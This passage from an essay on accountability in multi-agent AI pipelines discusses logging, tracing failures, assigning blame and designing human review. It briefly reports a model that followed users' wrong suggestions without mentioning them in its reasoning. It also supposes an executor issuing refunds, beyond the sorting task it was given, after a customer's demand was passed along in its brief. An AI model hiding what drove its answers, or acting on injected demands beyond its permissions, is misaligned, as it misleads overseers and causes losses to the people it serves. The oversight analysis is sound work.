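With these entries, a reviewer can trace a failure to the plan, the handoff, the execution or the check, as Oota and colleagues recommend. An executor that follows a bad plan and one that abandons a good plan may produce equally wrong results, but the two failures need different repairs.

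A complete record can be very long because models in a chain may read far more text than they write, as they did in the Lean project. Much of that input is presumably repeated, so software could store the repeated text once and note which calls received it.

Even a complete record is better evidence of what happened than of why it happened. The model that Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested followed the user's wrong suggestions without mentioning them in its reasoning. To find out whether one sentence in a brief caused a mistake, a reviewer can learn more by removing the sentence and rerunning the step several times than by asking the model to explain the mistake.

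### Who answers for a bad result

Suppose an executor pays out money because the orchestrator repeated a customer's demand for refunds in its brief. Under a rule like Barrak's, which assigns blame to the stage where an error first appeared, the brief would be at fault. The company would then know what to repair, but a model can't repay the money, so people still have to decide who is responsible.

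A developer made the refund possible by giving the sorting executors a tool for issuing refunds, and a manager may have decided that refunds didn't need approval. The employee asked only for sorted complaints and had no reason to expect any payments. The mail-order company chose to use the pipeline and controls its permissions, so it is the natural party to answer for the loss, even if it then has a claim against a supplier. The company that made the model bears more responsibility for faults that its customers could neither see nor prevent, such as a trait the model picked up in training.

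Having a person approve each step isn't enough if that person couldn't have noticed the problem. Someone who sees "issue refund" without the complaint can't tell whether the employee wanted a refund issued, and someone who has to approve 200 such steps will probably stop reading them. It makes more sense to hold one named person responsible for the whole job and give them access to the request, the briefs and the results, enough time to compare them, and the power to stop the run. In the complaints example, that could be the employee who made the request, if the system shows them the briefs as well as the finished table.
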